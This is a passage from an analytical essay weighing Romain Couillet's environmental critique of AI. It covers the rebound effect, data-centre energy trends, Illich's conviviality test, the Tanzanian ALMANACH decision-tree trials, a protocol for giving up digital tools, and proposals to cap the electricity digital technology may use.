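The expected saving is the energy people would save if their use of the technology stayed the same. Suppose a company cuts the energy per task tenfold and its customers then run twelve times as many tasks. The expected saving is 90%, but energy use rises by 20%, so the actual saving is −20%. The rebound is 1 − (−20/90), or 122%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

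Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became cheaper. Indirect rebound is when people spend the money or time they saved on something else that pollutes. Marquet and colleagues give the example of car-sharing apps, whose users may spend their savings on a flight.

Couillet does not seem to have set out the rebound argument at length under his own name. The 2021 paper does not use the term "rebound", which appears in his later work with Girard. In *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg*, Couillet and colleagues call for a drastic change in how researchers do AI, to suit a more resilient society. They also describe something close to a rebound. Ready-made software such as TensorFlow reduced the effort engineers needed, letting them use deep learning as a black box without being computer scientists. Use of deep learning then grew enormously, spreading within ten years to nearly every engineering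 discipline and the life sciences.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

The best-known evidence against backfire comes from *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet and colleagues, 2020). It reports that data centres' computing grew by 550% in the 2010s while their energy use grew by only 6%, which implies that energy per unit of computing fell by 84%.

Yet putting those numbers into the formula gives an expected saving of 84%, an actual saving of −6% and a rebound of 107%, so the decade usually cited as a success for efficiency would count as a slight backfire. This calculation assumes that computing would not have grown at all without the efficiency gains, but smartphones, streaming and online business were spreading anyway. If computing had tripled on 2010 equipment, energy use would have reached 3 times its old level instead of 1.06. The actual saving would then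 be 1.94 out of an expected 2.51, and the rebound would drop to 23%. The measurements are compatible with either figure, because nobody can observe how much computing people would have done with less efficient machines.

The same gap weakens many popular examples. Marquet and colleagues note that French cars used 20% less fuel per kilometre in 2012 than in 1990, while total consumption by road transport rose by 13%, which they attribute to more vehicles and more driving. Better engines made driving cheaper, but rising incomes also made it more affordable, and some of the extra drivers would have bought cars anyway.

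Growth has since resumed, and data centres used about 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Timing alone can't show that efficiency caused the growth. AI also became far more capable in those years, and investors paid for services that companies gave away or sold at a loss. Either of these would raise use without any efficiency gain.

A better test is whether the efficiency gain lowered the price enough to explain the growth in use. Backfire requires a 1% fall in cost to increase use by more than 1%. If electricity makes up a fifth of the cost of an AI task, a tenfold cut in electricity alone lowers the total cost by only 18%, which could hardly make use rise twelvefold. But a smaller model or better software also reduces the number of chips needed per task, and chips are the larger expense. The cost might then fall almost tenfold, which makes backfire much more plausible. So rebound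 is a stronger objection to efficient algorithms, Couillet's former subject, than to efficient cooling or power supplies.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the Jevons paradox to AI. They argue that its climate impact depends on how people adapt to it as well as on the machines, so researchers need to study behaviour as well as measure life-cycle impacts. In a passage that Gangloff quotes, they suggest that climate-friendly AI might require business models that "do not hinge on perpetual growth". They propose what researchers should study but do not measure a rebound for AI. In *The indirect rebound effects of AI as undone science*, Lacroux, Bugeau and Ligozat (2026) treat research on indirect rebounds as still to be done.

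Viseur (2025), in *Des fonctionnalités à coût maîtrisé*, is more optimistic. He expects AI to develop like most industrial products, with companies first improving what it does and then cutting the cost of making it. Chips are scarce, subscriptions barely cover costs, and competition keeps prices down, so developers have strong reasons to reduce the computation per answer. The computation needed for a given level of performance was already halving about every eight months. Costs have also limited use directly. Early paying users of GPT-4, for example, could send only 25 requests every three hours.

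His argument holds up well for the cost of each answer but poorly for the total. In his simulation, a user brings in an average of $1 a month and costs 10 cents in inference, so the provider breaks even at 5.8 million users and makes a profit of about $445 million a month at 500 million. He acknowledges that salaries and heavier tasks would reduce that profit, but a company with such returns has a strong incentive to expand. He was also reassured by slowing growth in ChatGPT's audience, which was then about 300 million people a week, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026.

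Users have also moved to tasks that need more computing. Viseur cites a finding that generating an image takes on average 61 times as much inference as generating text, and Gangloff cites one that generating a video takes 30 times as much energy as generating an image. This shift can cancel out efficiency gains even if the number of requests stays the same. Viseur accepts the IEA's forecast that data-centre electricity use will double in about five years, so his "controlled growth" is compatible with the increase that worries Couillet.

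What to do about the growth depends largely on its cause, but the growth figures fit two explanations. If efficiency gains drive total consumption up, Couillet was right to see little environmental value in the kind of research he gave up. If demand is growing mainly for other reasons, those gains are holding consumption below what it would otherwise be, and abandoning the research would make the footprint larger.

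## What does he want done instead, and what are the objections?

Couillet judges a tool qualitatively, by whether it is convivial, meaning that it extends people's control without creating dependence or inequality. He and his colleagues adopted this criterion in 2021 from Illich's book *La convivialité* (1973). A bicycle easily passes because it extends the distance a person can travel, almost anyone can get and repair one, and the owner can walk when it breaks. A car goes further, but it fails because it takes space and freedom of movement from people who don't drive.

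Illich also coined the term "radical monopoly" for a situation in which people can't live without a type of product, rather than one in which they have only one brand to choose from. Cars have a radical monopoly where shops and jobs have moved out of walking distance. Illich applied the idea to knowledge too, and the 2021 paper's complaint about specialised research comes from him. In his example, societies spend heavily on advanced surgery for a minority and neglect to teach everyone hygiene and basic care, which would generally cost less.

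A tool can pass this test while resources are plentiful and fail it when they run short. The authors expect fossil energy use to fall steeply, so fewer tools would pass over time. They therefore propose that research turn from deep neural networks, and the specialised processors that train them, to simple methods that run on a laptop, such as decision trees and logistic regression. These methods need little data and make sense to non-specialists. The authors would also keep the light networks already trained and older achievements such as Claude Shannon's information theory.

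The authors treat cutting fossil energy and shrinking the economy as roughly the same thing, but France and Britain have both cut their emissions since 1990 while their economies grew, though the cuts were slower than the climate target now requires. The authors also want research to maximise a "metric" of conviviality, which they never define. A laptop might not score well on it, because its owner can't repair the processor, which comes from the same industry as the chips the authors want to stop developing.

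They partly accept this. They say low-tech may use high-tech tools for now, provided that people can eventually do without the computer. Girard and colleagues give an example of such low-tech computing, a web server that five Grenoble students built from a salvaged smartphone and a solar panel.

### A decision tree on paper

The 2021 paper's main example is a diagnostic tool for sick children in Tanzania, developed by the team of the physician Valérie d'Acremont. A learning algorithm analysed local data to produce a decision tree on paper, usable without electricity or a doctor. According to Couillet and his co-authors, the team compared several algorithms and kept the one easiest to explain, which did at least as well as neural networks.

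They cite a talk and don't name the tool, but it is probably ALMANACH. De Santis, Kilowoko and colleagues (2017) published its statistical groundwork in *Predictive value of clinical and laboratory features for the main febrile diseases*, a study of 1,005 feverish children at two Tanzanian clinics. One of their methods builds a decision tree automatically. The program tries many yes-or-no questions, picks the one that best separates children with a disease from those without it, and repeats this within each group, up to four questions deep.

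The decision tree for malaria uses temperature, recent travel, jaundice and an enlarged liver. It detects 80% of cases and correctly rules out malaria in 64% of the other children. In the sample, it catches 84 of the 105 malaria cases and wrongly flags about 320 children, so only about one flagged child in five has malaria. Such a tree can help a health worker decide whom to test, but it is a poor basis for treatment.

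De Santis and colleagues say they were looking for useful combinations of symptoms, not ready-made guidelines. According to *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission*, the designers then built ALMANACH by modifying IMCI, an existing international guideline for treating children. If this is the tool Couillet meant, clinical knowledge contributed more, and the learning algorithm less, than his account suggests.

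The published trials support part of his argument. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* (Hardman, Chareka and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial that compared ALMANACH on paper, ALMANACH on a smartphone and usual care in 504 consultations at nine health facilities.

| Outcome | Usual care | Paper | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children prescribed an antibiotic | 70% | 26% | 25% |
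| Children checked for danger signs | 3% | 41% | 74% |
| Children needing an antibiotic who were prescribed one | 100% | 36% | 48% |

The paper version reduced prescriptions as much as the phone version did, which is a good result for low-tech. But health workers using paper were much less likely to check for danger signs, and they didn't prescribe an antibiotic to almost two thirds of the children who needed one. Those using the phone also missed more than half of such children, and the trial was too small to show that they did better than those using paper. An expert saw every child afterwards and decided the final treatment.

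The researchers responded by adding technology. A later trial compared ALMANACH with a smartphone tool that also used a blood-oxygen meter and rapid blood tests. Hardman and colleagues report that treatment failed in 2.3% of children with the new tool and 4.1% with ALMANACH, while antibiotic prescription rates were 11.5% and 29.7%, respectively. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports a much larger trial of the new tool's successor, with more than 44,000 consultations at 40 facilities. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with the successor and 70.1% without it, and children recovered about equally well.

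So the project has moved away from paper. The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute's project page, *DYNAMIC*, lists machine-learning features among the next steps and mentions occasional IT problems, which paper would avoid. D'Acremont's team hasn't ignored the footprint, since she co-authored *Resources consumption and environmental impacts of the DYNAMIC digital health intervention* (Karlen, Emery and colleagues, 2026), a life cycle assessment of the digital tool. The Tanzanian work is good evidence that simple, readable methods can be very useful, but not that people can then do without the device.

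### From redirecting research to dismantling

In 2021 Couillet and his co-authors proposed a gentle transition for AI researchers and closed with the words "Pourquoi pas?" (Why not?). His later academic work instead uses "ecological redirection", a framework that Alexandre Monnin, Emmanuel Bonnet and Diego Landivar developed in France. In this view, pollution is a condition of industrial activity, so better engineering can't be relied on to remove it, and societies have to choose which activities to give up and then dismantle them.

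People depend on existing systems for their living, so dismantling those systems must leave people another way to meet their needs. Somebody must also look after what remains, such as hazardous waste and polluted soil, which the framework calls "negative commons". The choice of what to close should be democratic.

Couillet is much less patient in his newspaper columns. In *Le cancer de l’intelligence artificielle*, from late 2025, he calls AI a cancer spreading through health institutions. His main target is SPRING, an €8.3 million project led from INRIA's Grenoble centre to develop humanoid robots to care for old people. According to the project's final report, which he quotes, patients found the robot frustrating, preferred human contact and worried about being filmed. The project's next steps included better design, staff education and procedures for informed consent. He describes this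 as manufacturing consent for something nobody wants, and recommends kicking the robot.

That column is about care and contains no figures on energy or carbon. Two other columns are mainly about teaching. In *GPT dans l’amphi*, he describes a course leader who withholds the answers to exercises so that students keep working, but lets them use ChatGPT, which produces the answers. He also reports students' accounts of a teacher who typed their questions into ChatGPT and read out the replies. In *Le grand remplacement des profs*, he asks his own class to consult a neighbour first, the teacher second and ChatGPT last. Everyone agrees, but almost everyone keeps a ChatGPT window open anyway, and by late April two students are still coming. He refuses to ban ChatGPT because, he says, computer scientists like him made the poison.

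Here Couillet applies the Illich test again, this time to dependence instead of energy. The student whose editor completed his code unasked couldn't find out how to turn the feature off, so he asked ChatGPT. Couillet's evidence is thin, since it comes from his own classes and conversations, and falling attendance doesn't measure how much anyone learned. But his objection to dependence would still hold if all electricity were clean, and it has become at least as important to his public case as the carbon figures.

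### A procedure for giving up digital tools

Girard and colleagues turned ecological redirection into a protocol for organisations in 2025, with Couillet as a co-author. It has four phases:

1. A researcher observes the organisation, interviews its members and sends out a short questionnaire, to map their "attachments": the reasons they like each digital tool or can't escape it. A graph then plots each tool's environmental impact against the strength of attachment to it.
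2. A group of at most 20 to 30 members, ideally chosen at random, attends two workshops. One covers the impacts of digital technology and the survey results. In the other, members imagine a desirable future for the organisation with fewer digital tools.
3. The group debates what to prevent, give up, replace or return to paper. It seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach one.
4. The organisation carries out the closures, with technical and practical help.

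The procedure is more careful than the columns. In one example, a school has an app for dyslexic pupils. Under the procedure, the school should keep the app and look for savings elsewhere, because the app has a small footprint and the pupils value it.

The researchers began trials in an eco-village that made little use of digital tools and a town hall that used them heavily. Both trials were still in the first phase at publication. The researchers were analysing survey material from the eco-village and collecting data at the town hall, so neither organisation had started giving anything up. Both groups were volunteers, who are probably more willing than a random sample would be.

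Even a successful trial might provide little evidence about environmental impact. The authors plan to count devices and digital services, measure screen time, and ask participants about their attachments, but none of these measures energy use or emissions. Where data on a tool's impact are missing, they suggest using its data traffic instead, although traffic was a poor indicator of energy use throughout the 2010s.

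They also doubt that the protocol will produce a full redirection, because organisations could spare only a few hours and a few people for it. They describe it as a "foot in the door". They expect it to be hard to spread in an economy committed to growth, so it can supplement national policy but not replace it.

### Could AI save more emissions than it causes?

If AI cuts emissions elsewhere by more than it adds, winding it down would harm the climate. Two estimates from 2025 support this objection.

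The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings would cut CO2 emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or around 5% of energy-related emissions. Data centres would emit about 300 million tonnes that year in its main scenario and 500 million in its highest, so only 21% to 36% of the potential savings would be needed to offset their emissions. But the agency warned that nothing then under way would ensure such wide adoption, and that the actual effect could be marginal.

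Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are more optimistic. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, while data centres and AI would emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion. They assume AI makes wind and solar power more productive (1.8 billion tonnes), helps alternative proteins replace meat and dairy (0.9 to 3 billion) and speeds up the move to electric and shared cars (0.5 to 0.6 billion). More than half of the upper estimate depends on what people choose to eat. Better software may improve meat substitutes, but it can't make people buy them. Policy might also achieve some of these changes without AI.

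In 2021 Couillet and his co-authors wrote that no study reported a net benefit from combining 5G networks, connected devices and AI, after accounting for making, installing and running the equipment. These estimates don't quite refute that, because they are scenarios of what AI could save rather than measurements of what it has saved, and they set the savings mainly against the electricity used by data centres, not the manufacture of millions of sensors. Still, saying that no study reports a net benefit is no longer an adequate answer to the objection.

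The 2021 paper begins to make a better argument. It observes that environmental uses of AI, such as monitoring wildlife, are usually by-products of investment made for other purposes, so a fair account would include the footprint of the whole industry. The 2025 protocol, citing The Shift Project, adds that the indirect effects of digital technology are highly uncertain. The protocol doesn't discuss either estimate, and neither do the three columns.

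A more useful distinction is between kinds of AI. Forecasting a wind farm's output or adjusting a building's heating usually takes a small, specialised model, while much of the growth in electricity demand comes from large general-purpose ones. A society could probably keep many of the savings and forgo much of the computing. Couillet's 2021 preference for simple methods is compatible with that approach, but calling all AI a cancer is not.

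### Clean power and work that moves abroad

Clean electricity would remove most of the emissions from running AI, but Couillet's side can reasonably reply that the metals and the toxic effects of manufacturing would remain. The 2025 protocol also rejects the assumption that technology can separate economic activity from environmental damage far enough and fast enough. For carbon alone, this underestimates what a clean grid can do, as the difference in emissions between French and American electricity shows.

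Timing is a bigger problem for the clean-power objection. Jancovici and Ferreboeuf (2025), in *AI*, an opinion piece in the newspaper *Les Echos*, point out that demand from data centres is already prompting new gas plants in the United States and coal plants in China. They warn that France, despite its large electricity exports now, will have little to spare later, since official plans leave out a few dozen TWh of possible demand. Until more clean power plants are built, the clean power that data centres use can't go towards replacing petrol cars and gas boilers.

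In the 2021 paper, the protocol and the three columns, Couillet doesn't answer the objection that work will move abroad. This objection is serious for a French campaigner, because a training run that moves from the French grid to an average American one emits about eight times as much. If a chip factory near Grenoble closed and its customers kept buying chips, they would order from another factory, perhaps one with weaker rules on water and discharges. The local river would be cleaner, but world emissions might not fall.

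Reducing demand largely avoids this problem. If a town hall gives up a digital service, no foreign town hall has to take over its requests. That is a good reason to prefer the protocol to factory closures, although one town hall has a tiny effect. The 2021 paper also argues for acting alone, because a society that can manage with less technology will cope better when energy runs short, whatever other countries do. How much this helps depends on whether energy does run short.

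### A limit instead of closure

Jean-Marc Jancovici and Hugues Ferreboeuf share much of Couillet's diagnosis. They are the president and the digital director of The Shift Project, the think tank whose growth figures he used in 2021. They blame the free, general-purpose chatbots of American companies for the rapid growth in uses, and say that businesses often get better results from specialised systems or older kinds of AI. They also write that a simple AI query uses ten times the energy of a web search. That ratio is probably out of date, because Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini request is close to the 0.3 it gave for a search in 2009.

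Their remedy is much milder than his. Europe would set a ceiling on the electricity that digital technology may use in 5, 10 and 25 years, and a public debate would decide which uses deserve a share of that electricity. They warn that without a plan, European data centres could triple their consumption in ten years, adding 200 TWh. They don't say in the article how high the ceiling should be.

A ceiling deals directly with the rebound effect. More efficient chips would allow more computing within the limit, but total electricity use couldn't rise, so research into efficiency would again be worth doing. A ceiling would also spare a government from judging whether each tool is convivial. But an electricity limit doesn't cover mining or the manufacture of imported equipment, and companies could meet it by renting computers outside Europe. To prevent companies from avoiding the limit this way,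 Europe would also have to count the computing it buys abroad, which is far harder to measure than the computing it hosts.
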